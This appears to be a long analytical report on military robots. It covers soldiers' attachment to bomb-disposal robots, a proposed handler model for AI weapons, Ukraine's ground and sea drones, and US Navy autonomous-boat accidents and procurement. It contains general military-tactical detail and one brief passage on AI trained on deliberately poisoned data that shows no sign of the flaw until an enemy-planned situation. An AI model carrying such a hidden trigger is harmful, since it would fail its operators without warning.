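Some differences between these experiments and military service suggest soldiers would be more protective of their robots than the participants were. Fraune's students met their robots just before the game, whereas Brady had four months to learn the quirks of one machine. Fraune thought loyalty to machine-like robots might grow with longer contact.

A physical robot also seems to evoke more sympathy than a simulated one. In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, a robot played Sudoku with participants, started to malfunction, and told them it had a virus and was afraid of losing its memory in a repair. A researcher then came in and reset it. People felt more empathy when the robot was in the room than when it was simulated, so the Wen experiment may underestimate the effect of a real robot.

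Soldiers who spare a robot may have to take its place, which gives them a reason to send it. Even when they hold it back, their motive may be practical, as Brady's perhaps was. A better experiment would let bomb-disposal teams train with one robot for several weeks, then offer them a choice between that robot and a second one with identical controls and equipment. If they kept sending the unfamiliar robot on the most dangerous jobs, attachment would be a much more convincing explanation, because a practical preference for familiar controls would lead them to send the robot they knew.

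Many future officers are wary of robots rather than attached to them. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) describes a survey of 800 trainee officers at Australia's military academy, a large majority of whom did not want to go on operations with some robots. The article describes them as frontline personnel, but they were still in training, and experience might make them more or less willing. It suggests letting soldiers practise with robots in computer games first. Some attachment to robots might also help an army with this problem.

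### Team-mate, tool or working dog

The University of South Australia's release states that people must accept a robot as a team-mate before it can fully join a team, and that designers have long worked on human features for this reason. Some evidence suggests that a bond helps with the work. In Workplace Insight's *People work better with robots when they see them as teammates*, researchers report that students who formed an emotional connection with a robot completed their tasks faster. MIT Media Lab's *Emotionally Aware Robot Teammates* describes humanoid robots that express emotion to support people in stressful work such as search and rescue, and reports that this improved how the team functioned. However, armies often buy robots so that they can be sacrificed, and finishing a task faster doesn't show whether someone would sacrifice the robot.

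Markus Paulus, a psychologist at LMU Munich who worked on the rescue dilemma, therefore warned, in remarks that Boing Boing reprinted, that attempts to humanise robots "should not go too far" because they could conflict with the robots' purpose of helping people. This is a good reason not to give a bomb-disposal robot a face or a frightened voice, but leaving out such features would not have prevented most of the attachments that Carpenter recorded, since a TALON is a tracked box with an arm. Designers also cannot control what soldiers call a robot. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, expects soldiers to see human traits in military AI as well, and notes that people have described AI in human terms since the field began.

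Wood would rather have soldiers treat an AI system as a handler treats a military working dog. Nobody can fully explain a complex AI system's behavior, but the same is true of dogs, and armies have long used them. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about the causes of animal behavior. Wood concludes that being familiar with the system matters more to a team than being able to see how it works. Someone who knows the system well and has some technical knowledge may sense that it is about to go wrong before they can say why.

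Some writers also compare unpredictable weapons to child soldiers. Wood rejects this comparison because children under the stress of war are far less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use. Others speak of centaurs, which are half human and half horse. In Wood's view, this makes the machine sound like an extension of its operator, the way David's robot was an extension of his hands, and hides the possibility that it will do something the operator never intended.

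Handlers would start working with an AI system while it was still in training. They would learn what data it was trained on and try to trick or break it to find out where it fails. In the field, they would judge whether conditions were safe enough to let it operate on its own, and they would have to halt a strike that threatened too much harm to civilians. Afterwards they would help technicians find the causes of any mistakes. They would also be accountable for the results, which is Wood's reply to the fear that nobody could be. The operator of the roadside gun, in the cellar, would already have watched it misidentify trucks on a test range and would know which kinds of truck and weather caused its errors.

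Wood acknowledges several places where the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake is usually specific to one situation, but an AI system's mistake often points to a wider flaw, and if the system runs on many networked machines, the flaw can spread to all of them. A dog may fail because it panics, while an AI system may fail because of bad or deliberately poisoned training data, a programming error or enemy jamming. This difference is a serious problem for the whole approach, because a handler can learn to recognise a frightened dog, but a system trained on poisoned data may show no sign of it until it meets the situation the enemy planned for. Dogs can also show sincerity towards their handlers, and it is unclear how an AI system could.

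Wood also wants to keep the bond weaker than a handler's bond with a dog. Armies use robots to take risks in place of people, and want them to be expendable and replaceable with identical ones. A soldier who valued a robot above a human life, including his own, would defeat that purpose. Wood's evidence that this could happen is the stories of Scooby Doo and the soldier who ran under machine-gun fire, which both rest on second-hand accounts. The Wen experiment gives better support for a more modest worry, that people will do extra work or take extra risks to spare a robot they like.

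To weaken the bond without losing the familiarity, Wood suggests pairing each handler with an AI program that engineers can load into one robot after another. If a bomb destroyed the vehicle, the handler would keep the same program. This would have been little help to Brady, who disliked getting used to another robot's controls. The handler could also become attached to the software instead of the vehicle. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining a system after it makes a mistake, and a handler who had grown fond of the program might resist needed changes.

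Wood asks handlers to regard the system as a collaborator while remembering that it is not an agent. But the students in Fraune's study began to protect robots after little more than a brief introduction, a coloured armband and a shared score, so calling a weapon a collaborator may encourage the attachment that Wood wants to limit. Wood presents the approach as a sketch and expects armies to adjust the balance with each generation of soldiers. A trial of handler training would have to record both how often handlers caught the system's mistakes and how often they held a robot back when they should have sent it.

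## Ground robots in Ukraine

Foster-Miller estimated that its robots did about 20,000 explosive-removal jobs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ukrainian ground robots made more trips than that in August 2026 alone. Most carried food, water and ammunition to the front or brought wounded soldiers back, while an operator steered from a distance.

Ukraine gave these jobs to robots because it is short of soldiers and because drones can find and hit almost anything that moves near the front. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. In some sectors, no more than twelve soldiers held five to ten kilometres of front. An army this short of soldiers has a strong reason to send a machine instead, so the worry that soldiers will grow too fond of their robots to risk them is less likely to come true in Ukraine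 than in an army with more soldiers.

### A night run near Vovchansk

Early in 2026, reporters from Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency, spent nearly twelve hours with a robot crew of the 57th Motorised Infantry Brigade near Vovchansk, a ruined town close to the Russian border. According to their report, *Evacuation Under Fire*, the crew planned to use one robot to take food to the most forward positions and bring back a wounded soldier, and another to deliver supplies and collect a damaged mortar.

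The work started in a garage, where the crew replaced bearings and checked tracks, the parts that fail most often. Robots arrive "raw", according to an electrician with the call sign Senia, so the crew welds on parts and re-solders the communications and camera components. Senia also drives the robots because the unit has too few people to separate the two jobs.

Some of the crew loaded the robot into a pickup, collected the supplies and drove over rough ground to the launch point. The pilot, a former infantryman called Serhii, waited at a control post. The bad weather suited them because snow, rain and fog keep many drones away. At the launch point, the men checked the connection, the robot rolled off the pickup and set out along a pre-programmed route, and the pickup hurried back to safety. Soon afterwards a caller reported that a vehicle had lost half its engine. This was apparently the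 pickup, because the robot kept going.

Serhii guided the robot around craters and debris for hours. Late in the evening it reached the first stop, where soldiers came out to take the cargo. He then drove it to the wounded man. Soldiers laid the man on the robot's platform and covered him with a blanket, and Serhii turned the robot back. Deep in the night it met a pickup, which rushed the man to a medical post.

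Serhii could do all this from a control post because the link had improved. Khartiia, a National Guard formation that pioneered ground robots, started running supplies with them in 2024. Its first robots had no cameras and took commands by radio, which hills could block and the enemy could jam. A drone had to fly above each robot to show the operator the way and relay the signal. *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026) reports that in 2025 the unit switched to the satellite internet service Starlink and put cameras on the robots, so operators no longer had to sit at the front. Besides the satellite link, crews still need backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. When the GPS signal disappears, Senia said, the crew navigates by map with help from reconnaissance.

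A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that attack drones were "the number-one threat" to ground robots, and units avoided moving the robots in daylight. The robots are slow targets. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a Khartiia robot called Tarhan that carries nearly 200 kilograms through snow and mud at about eight kilometres per hour, so a ten-kilometre trip takes an hour and a quarter each way. The commander of the Vovchansk crew's battalion said that a planned ten kilometres easily becomes twenty, so the crew must also watch the battery.

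Ground robots still need many people to run them. Tarhan's trip needed mechanics, a driver, a sergeant, soldiers to load it and an operator dozens of kilometres away. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, but that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. The work is exhausting. One evacuation near Vovchansk can take 15 to 20 hours, not counting preparation, and some pilots work for nearly two days on two or three hours of sleep. Such exhaustion makes it harder to judge what is on a screen, which is especially serious if the robot carries a gun.

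### What the official counts include

The Ukrainian military logs robot missions in DELTA, its digital combat system. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), published by Meanwhile in Ukraine, reports that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. By early September the total for the year was about 112,000. These figures cover only supply and evacuation missions.

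Other reports describe the missions in the DELTA series differently. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) gives more than 100,000 "frontline missions" by 20 August, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat in the August figure. But the DELTA series would have passed 100,000 at about that date without any combat missions, so all three sources probably use the same count. NV (2026) gives 66,000 missions by the end of July, which matches the DELTA total for the end of June.

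Combat would be a small share of ground robot missions if other units resemble the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading users. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. However, a ground forces officer said in a 2025 briefing, reported by Small Wars Journal, that supply and evacuation made up 47 percent of missions nationally. The share may have grown since, or the officer may have counted engineering work and other tasks that the brigade does not count.

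The mission counts are weak evidence of success. A logged mission may not have delivered anything, and units have a reason to log as many as they can because the armed forces award them points for robot missions and rank them. Official figures on Russian robots are also unreliable. Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's tally for the whole war was 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Perhaps one figure includes damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones.

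Other evidence also points to rapid growth, though the exact totals are uncertain. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025, and a year later they were delivering 300 tons a month. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. By late July 2026 the Defence Ministry had signed contracts for another 22,000.

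### Assaults without infantry

Combat missions are a small share of the total but attract most of the attention. In December 2024, Khartiia carried out what the Lowy Institute calls the first documented all-robot assault, using armed ground robots, ground robots carrying explosives, and aerial drones. According to Hill, one of the exploding robots never reached its target, and the machine-gun robot jammed after about 180 shots and then got stuck. The rest still drove a Russian platoon out of its positions.

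The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, has since made such attacks routine. Its specialist unit, NC13, grew out of two operations in 2025. In one, a single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days. In the other, robots attacked a Russian position and took prisoners. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, described both in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). In nine months the unit carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, as well as 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. In one operation the crews loaded three bombs onto a trailer, had it pulled onto a Russian supply bridge, and blew it up.

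NC13 also advertises 6,000 lives saved. Zinkevych explained that this is the number of people the robots replaced. The army might have to send up to eight soldiers to destroy a dugout, while NC13 sends two exploding robots. Most of those soldiers would presumably have come back alive, so the number of lives saved must be far lower. It is also unclear how the unit reached 6,000, since eight people for each of its roughly 400 strikes would make 3,200.

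Khartiia's Lava regiment attacked a group of Russian soldiers in a building in Kupiansk using only machines, killing ten. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* dates the attack to February 2026 and says the regiment kept it secret for some time. On 13 April President Zelenskyy announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war" (quoted by UNITED24 Media). Given the attacks of 2024 and 2025, his claim of a first seems to depend on whether taking a position means driving the enemy out, taking prisoners or holding the ground afterwards.

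A Khartiia officer attributed the progress to how well commanders, staff and operators were trained, and told the Deccan Herald that nothing fundamentally new had appeared.

In the largest reported attack, in early November 2026, 28 armed robots of Ukraine's Third Army Corps advanced on Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, according to Russian Telegram channels. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists 18 robots with two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers, and eight packed with explosives. The Russians said that they had beaten the attack off. They used attack drones and air-dropped bombs, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026).

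All these figures come from the Russian side, which had reasons to exaggerate both the threat and its own success, but Ukrainian outlets accepted the outcome. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) conceded that the Russian drones had won, but argued that this would matter little because Ukraine was building robots by the tens of thousands. 24 Канал considered the precedent more important than the territory, since no Ukrainian infantry took part and so none died. That is a real improvement on a failed infantry assault, but robots cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can, so even a successful robot attack may need soldiers to follow it.

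### Who steers and who shoots

In most of these attacks the robots were remotely operated weapons. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a visit to NC13's command centre, where operators held controllers, watched a black-and-white picture and fired a robot's machine gun into a line of trees. These operators chose where to shoot, as the operator of the roadside gun does under remote operation.

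Software is doing more of the driving. The Vovchansk robot started out on a programmed route, although Serhii steered it around obstacles. In October 2026 the Lava regiment announced its first combat supply mission by a robot with artificial intelligence, which covered 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route without an operator, according to LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026). A person drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres or so. Distance is an imperfect measure of independence, because a robot can follow a track for 18 kilometres and still need a person to keep it from getting stuck in a single crater.

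A supply robot that drives itself raises few legal problems, but one that carries explosives is harder to classify. The Third Army Corps uses heavy drones to drop exploding robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and 24 Канал reports that the robots then travel autonomously to assigned targets. A robot that only finds its way to a dugout picked by a person fits the Pentagon's description of a semi-autonomous weapon, while one that chose among the dugouts it came across would be an autonomous weapon. In the published accounts, a person picks the target. A few armed robots, including one that a sea drone put ashore on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026, also have software that helps with aiming, but this does not mean that they decide whom to shoot.

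Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to automate more of its ground robots' work. Ground robots also lose radio contact more easily than aircraft, because hills and vegetation block the signal. 24 Канал suggests controlling them through a fibre-optic cable or using more artificial intelligence. Hill doubts that cable will be enough, because it snaps on rough ground and long missions increase the risk of a break. The remaining options are better radio and satellite links, or robots that can keep working without contact with an operator.

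### Surrendering to a robot

Russian soldiers have surrendered to these machines. The 3rd Assault Brigade said its robot attack in July 2025 ended in surrender, and NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots. Such surrenders remain rare. In the autumn of 2026 the corps took at least 250 prisoners in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in which it used both robots and soldiers.

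The ban on attacking a soldier who surrenders applies even if he faces only a robot, as long as he clearly shows that he is surrendering and neither fights on nor tries to escape. His safety still depends on someone noticing him and being able to respond. An operator with a good picture can see raised hands and stop firing, but one who is spraying a tree line with gunfire while watching black-and-white video may not see a man among the trees. An exploding robot cannot take anyone prisoner, but its operator can still halt it if the link works.

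Remote operation may make surrender safer in one respect. Infantry who see an enemy with his hands up must consider that he may be hiding a grenade, and they may shoot out of fear. A robot's operators risk only the robot, so they can wait. A robot that picked targets by itself would lose this advantage unless its software could recognise surrender.

What happens after the surrender is less clear. A robot cannot search a prisoner, bandage him or protect him from his own side's drones as he walks towards captivity. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who cannot evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. That rule covers prisoners who have fallen into the enemy's power. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this includes a man with a robot's machine gun pointed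 at him by an operator dozens of kilometres away, though shooting him is banned in either case.

### How long a robot lasts

The best available numbers on losses come from Khartiia. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says a robot used to last 12 to 15 missions but now lasts three or four near Kupiansk. A company commander in the Lava regiment, call sign Mathematician, gave the same figure for Kupiansk and 15 to 20 missions for other parts of the front. Dividing 100 by the average number of missions a robot survives gives the losses per 100 missions.

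| Place and time | Missions per robot | Robots lost per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 12 to 15 | about 7 to 8 |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 3 to 4 | 25 to 33 |
| Other sectors, August 2026 | 15 to 20 | 5 to about 7 |

Losses near Kupiansk have therefore roughly quadrupled. These figures are estimates from commanders in one corps and are probably rounded. They cannot apply to the whole front. At three or four missions per robot, Ukraine would have lost 6,300 to 8,400 robots in August's 25,143 missions, whereas the Defence Ministry had been signing contracts for about 3,100 a month. If deliveries kept pace with the contracts, the average robot had to last about eight missions for the fleet to stay the same size.

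The robots' lives became shorter mainly because Russia started to hunt them. Hill describes Russian drone teams that only hunt robots, and drones that drop mines on the roads most robots follow. A robot also stops if it loses a wheel or track, or if a blast breaks its antenna. A robot that survives can still get stuck or turn back. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots failed to reach their destination four times out of five.

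Crews and manufacturers are working on armour, backup links, and sensors that detect an approaching drone so that the robot can shoot it down or catch it in a net. Hill considers speed the best protection, because the enemy has less time to find and attack a faster robot. The "Persian elephants" in Mukhina's title are the current slow robots, and the commander would prefer faster "Arabian steeds".

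Even near Kupiansk, sending robots instead of soldiers is probably worth it for Ukraine. Hornet, the operator who drove Tarhan, told Frontliner that the state loses about fifty million, presumably in hryvnias, when it loses two soldiers with their armoured vehicle and equipment, and about one million when it loses a robot. If a robot lasts three or four missions, each mission costs about 250,000 to 330,000 in lost robots. At those prices, robots are cheaper if the Russians would destroy a crewed vehicle more than once in 150 to 200 trips. The comparison is less favourable to robots when loads are included, because an armoured vehicle carries far more than a robot's 200 kilograms. But Hornet's figures also value a soldier's life at fifteen million, which few armies or families would accept as the full loss.

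### Six robots for one soldier

Commanders have been willing to lose several robots to rescue one person. A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, but the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko writes that the operation looks disastrous by traditional measures of attrition, but was justifiable compared with sending one rescue team after another over the same ground.

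That route must have been far more dangerous than an ordinary supply run. If each robot had a one-in-three chance of being lost, as near Kupiansk at its worst, six losses in a row would happen about once in 700 attempts. If four out of five were lost, it would happen about once in four attempts. People are also more likely to retell a rescue that succeeded than an attempt that ended with the soldier's death.

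Unlike a supply robot, an evacuation robot carries a passenger on the return trip, and an attack may kill them. Bidochko argues that losing a robot does not cause another casualty, but in an evacuation this is true only on the way out. In March 2026 a robot called Bizon spent twelve hours fetching a casualty near Pokrovsk, about twelve kilometres each way, along a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. An attack drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. The 3rd Assault Brigade now evacuates all its wounded and dead from the battlefield by robot, which leaves the wounded alone on a slow platform for hours, without a medic.

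### A hunk of iron called Lucky

In the most quoted remark from the Reuters visit to NC13, the speaker said that robots need no food, water or logs for a shelter, so "we don't need to feel for them", and called the robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". Hornet told Frontliner that a destroyed robot was just a piece of metal, worth nothing compared with a human life. A Khartiia staff officer told UNITED24 Media that robots and drones were weapons, merely tools for reaching the enemy.

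Other soldiers talk about their robots more the way Carpenter's bomb-disposal technicians did. In the Vovchansk garage, the crew told Ukrinform that each robot seemed to have its own character. When one "doesn't like" something, they said, the vehicle and the internet stop working too. They called it Lucky because it could reach places that others couldn't. They named another Rule Breaker for missions it had carried out under the enemy's nose. When Tarhan refused to leave its trailer, Demon, the sergeant in charge of the delivery, called it "quad-bro" and wondered aloud whether he could sweet-talk it into moving. The reporter thought he was talking half to the machine and half to the operator.

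This is anthropomorphism, and perhaps some affection, but it does not establish a bond. The soldiers were joking in front of journalists, and nobody reported grief over a lost robot. The one report of tears is ambiguous. A robot from the Vovchansk crew had gone to collect two lost infantrymen when a Russian drone began dropping bombs. The robot's armour saved the men, but a fragment pierced a battery, and the pilot kept driving while the robot burned. The battalion commander remembered him panicking and in tears, "as if the smoke got in his eyes". The infantrymen were apparently on board, so the pilot may have been crying out of fear for them rather than for the robot.

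Crews in Ukraine may form weaker bonds with their robots than soldiers did in Iraq, because they have less time with them. Brady had four months to learn his robot's quirks, whereas a robot near Kupiansk that went out every night would be gone within a week. But when most robots are lost quickly, one that survives can become special to its crew. The Vovchansk crew named Lucky and Rule Breaker for what the robots had done, and a robot lost on its second trip would have done too little to be named that way. If time together matters, crews should name and miss their robots more often in quiet sectors, where the robots last 15 to 20 missions, than near Kupiansk. Nobody seems to have checked, although it would take little more than a questionnaire and the units' own loss records.

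Distance probably weakens attachment too. In Frontliner's account of two Khartiia men, Demon, who stood beside Tarhan, talked to it, while Hornet, who saw only its camera picture from far away, called such robots pieces of metal. Two men are too few to prove this, though, and the Vovchansk pilots are not really distant from their robots, because they repair them in the garage before driving them. The welding and soldering makes a factory product partly their own. Hill reports that Khartiia also modifies almost every robot it receives.

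A large supply of robots should make each one easier to give up, and Ukraine buys them to be expendable. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, contrasts them with the more complicated machines that American forces are acquiring. But there are still too few at the front. Mathematician's company has converted machine-gun robots into supply carriers, so it has had to turn down some fire-support missions. The shortage gives a commander there a good practical reason to hold a robot back, which an outsider might mistake for fondness.

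None of these accounts describes a crew that spared a robot out of affection and put a person at risk instead. The rescue of the trapped soldier suggests the opposite, since his comrades sent a seventh robot after losing six, though that choice, like Brady's, was an easy one. Supply runs on which only cargo is at stake would be a better test, because a crew that wanted to protect Lucky could keep it in the garage for another night and give the weather as the reason.

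To improve efficiency, the commander of the Vovchansk battalion plans to split his crews into repair teams, engineers and pilots. The split would also allow a comparison of how repairing and driving robots affect soldiers' bonds with them. If pilots who no longer repair their robots stop naming them, while the mechanics carry on, then working on a machine by hand matters more to the bond than driving it through danger.

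## Sea drones in the Black Sea and the US Navy

Ukraine has hardly any warships, yet its sea drones have helped drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. Reuters reported in August 2025 that these boats often look like speedboats without seats, cost close to $250,000 each and are mostly remote-controlled. The US Navy wants boats that can travel in swarms without human command, which can cost up to a few million dollars per speedboat. Ukraine improved its simple boats from one attack to the next, while the Americans spent years on prototypes and had two alarming accidents during tests in 2025.

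### Steering a boat from the shore

A Ukrainian operator steers the boat from land, often hundreds of kilometres away, using a screen and hand controls. Cameras on the boat, usually including a thermal one for night attacks, send pictures over a satellite link that also carries the steering commands. The cameras sit so low that waves can block the view, and a distant ship first appears as only a smudge on the horizon.

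Software mainly helps with the crossing. An autopilot can steer the boat from one map point to the next, and the operator takes over for the approach. The Russian port of Novorossiysk is roughly 600 kilometres from Odesa in a straight line, which would take a boat fifteen hours at 40 kilometres an hour. The actual trip is longer because the boat has to go around Crimea. Steering by hand all that time would exhaust the remote crew before the attack began.

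A remotely steered boat depends on its communications link. In 2022 an early attack on the Russian base at Sevastopol reportedly failed because the Starlink satellite service did not work around Crimea. The boats lost contact and washed ashore.

### From ramming ships to shooting at aircraft

The first sea drones were floating bombs that operators drove into ships' hulls. In early 2024 several of them hit the Russian missile boat Ivanovets one after another and sank it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published the pictures from the drones' cameras.

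Russia sent helicopters and jets to hunt the sea drones, so Ukraine armed some of them with missiles made for fighter aircraft. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that one of its Magura drones shot down a Mi-8 helicopter near Crimea on 31 December 2024, and that its drones shot down a Su-30 fighter near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. The agency's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, soon raised the number of jets to two and said the missiles were American Sidewinders. Russian military bloggers acknowledged the loss of one Su-30, so that claim is fairly well supported, but the evidence for a second jet is largely Budanov's own statement.

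A Sidewinder homes in on heat. The operator has to point the missile towards the aircraft until its seeker picks up the engines, and after launch the missile steers itself. Because a person has chosen the aircraft, this is closer to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon than to an autonomous one. The seeker cannot distinguish a fighter from an airliner, so the operator has to identify the aircraft using the cameras on a small, rocking boat and whatever other information the crew has. Even air-defence crews with much better equipment have shot down the wrong aircraft.

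By 2026 the boats were also carrying other drones. TechRadar's *Ukraine says its drone boat just hit Russian radar sites* describes a Magura that launched small attack drones against Crimea in August, reportedly hitting equipment from two Russian radar systems. A boat can bring such drones within range of targets they could not reach from the Ukrainian shore.

In September, Ukraine reportedly won the first battle between two naval drones with a salvo from a gun turret. Cawley (2026), in *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine*, calls the boats autonomous but the turret "remote". If a person aimed and fired the gun over a link, this was a fight between two remotely operated boats, however much they steered themselves.

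### The landing on the Kinburn Spit

In 2022 Russian forces occupied the Kinburn Spit, a narrow strip of sand at the mouth of the Dnipro. Bidochko recounts that in August 2024 Ukrainian special forces crossed the water to the spit, fought, destroyed equipment and withdrew. In July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade published a video of a landing without soldiers.

*Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (Newdick, 2026) describes the video, which combines footage from the boat, the ground robot and a drone overhead. The boat, driven by an outboard motor, runs onto the beach and lowers a bow ramp. A wheeled robot with a machine gun rolls off, drives inland and fires at a target beyond the beach. The boat then leaves. It is unclear whether anyone tried to recover the robot.

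The brigade called this the first combat mission of its type that it knew of. York (2026), in *'A new era of war begins'*, notes that the brigade gave no details of damage or casualties. There is some doubt about whether any Russians were there. Ukraine's southern command had announced on 25 June that the Russians were retreating from the spit, and Newdick thought the landing might have been reconnaissance, a demonstration of the technology, or both. Two weeks later the regional commander, Denys Nosikov, told 24 Канал that Russian soldiers were still holding out in burrows there and had almost no way to leave. He said the landing was part of a larger operation involving a second brigade. His account makes a real target more likely, although he had an interest in presenting the landing as more than a stunt.

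Newdick says the robot is probably from the Rys family, made by the Ukrainian company Roboneers. Robots of this type typically have a ballistic computer, which corrects the aim, and software that helps detect, track and engage targets. Bidochko describes the gun as a remotely operated module with AI-assisted targeting. The video cannot show how far the operator left the choice of target to the software.

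The landing kept the brigade's soldiers off a beach within reach of Russian artillery and drones, but as far as anyone has shown, it achieved much less than the 2024 raid. The robot fired at something and may have stayed behind, whereas soldiers can also search a bunker or discover that it is empty.

### Two accidents off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off the Californian coast to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat drove into its starboard side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and had two sources verify them.

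A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat before the crew could get clear, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. Nobody was seriously hurt in either accident, but a vessel under tow should be the least dangerous one in a test.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents, including a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests on one anonymous source.

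According to a U.S. Navy fact file on BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the Navy is developing and demonstrating autonomy software from both government and industry for its small vessels. This lets the Navy replace poor software without buying new boats. It also means that one company's program may send a stop command to another company's engine controls, and the boat will stop only if both interpret the command in the same way. The combined system can therefore fail even if each part has passed its own tests.

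After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and Reuters did not report that the company's software had caused the accidents. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks. Its admiral had lost his job two months earlier over a separate complaint to the Navy's inspector general.

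### Thirty ships on order

The Navy had other problems besides the accidents. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, is the public version of a secret report finished in March 2025, before either accident. Its auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and found that senior leaders kept changing, that priorities changed with them, and that robot programs had to compete for money with submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy also tended to set a robot's requirements at the start, as it does for a destroyer, so the design could not change much as engineers learned what worked.

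In December 2025 the Navy put its robotic systems under a single buying office led by Rebecca Gassler. In written testimony, Gassler described such offices as a way to give individual leaders authority and accountability. The Navy also cancelled a programme for medium-sized attack vessels that would have needed another 12 to 18 months of prototyping, and instead invited companies to offer ships they had already developed. Gassler expected the change to bring vessels into the fleet at least a year sooner.

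In May 2026 the U.S. Navy chose seven companies for tests at sea, due to finish by October (U.S. Navy, 2026). Each company whose vessel passed would receive $15 million and could compete for production orders. On 29 September, Trevithick (2026) reported that the Navy had ordered 30 "medium" uncrewed vessels. A month later, Seck (2026) reported a drone boat's first deployment and said the Navy wanted drone boats to have a more visible role.

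These medium vessels are much larger than Ukraine's boats. Saronic's entry, the Marauder, is 180 feet long and can carry 150 tonnes up to 5,400 nautical miles, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). In April Gassler told senators that the Navy planned to spend about $6.2 billion on roughly 70 medium vessels, including upkeep, assuming each would last five years. That is about $89 million per vessel, or the price of some 350 Ukrainian sea drones. This comparison makes the Ukrainian boats look like better value than they are, since many of them blow up on their first mission and none could carry a Marauder's load across an ocean.

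The planned load is mostly shipping containers of sensors, supplies or weapons. At the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Senator Tim Kaine pointed out that the Navy had already tried interchangeable equipment on its littoral combat ships, with poor results. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, director of surface warfare, replied that those ships had combined new hulls, new systems and a new kind of modularity, until the whole thing "collapsed under its own weight". This time, companies must fit existing systems into a standard container that takes power, cooling water and data from the ship.

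That removes some of the risk, but the data connection still relies on one company's equipment correctly interpreting data from another's. A communication error like the one off California, if it occurred between a ship and a missile container, could have far worse consequences than damage to a boat.

The small boats have had a more erratic history. Under the Pentagon's Replicator programme, set up in 2023 to buy thousands of drones quickly, the Navy had to buy a batch of these boats. Senator Rick Scott complained at the hearing that the Navy had then planned to cut their funding to zero. But by June 2026 Saronic had a production contract worth more than $400 million for its 24-foot boat, the Corsair, so the collision evidently did not end the company's prospects. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that the Navy should routinely experiment during operations. Ukraine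 learned in roughly this way, although it had little choice and learned by losing boats to an enemy.

### What is harder at sea

A drone ship may have nobody within a day's sailing, whereas a ground robot near the front usually travels between soldiers and a mechanic. The Marauder would need nine days to cover its full range at 25 knots. In that time, a blocked fuel filter or loose cable that a sailor could fix in ten minutes might leave it adrift, and an enemy could then tow it away with its equipment on board.

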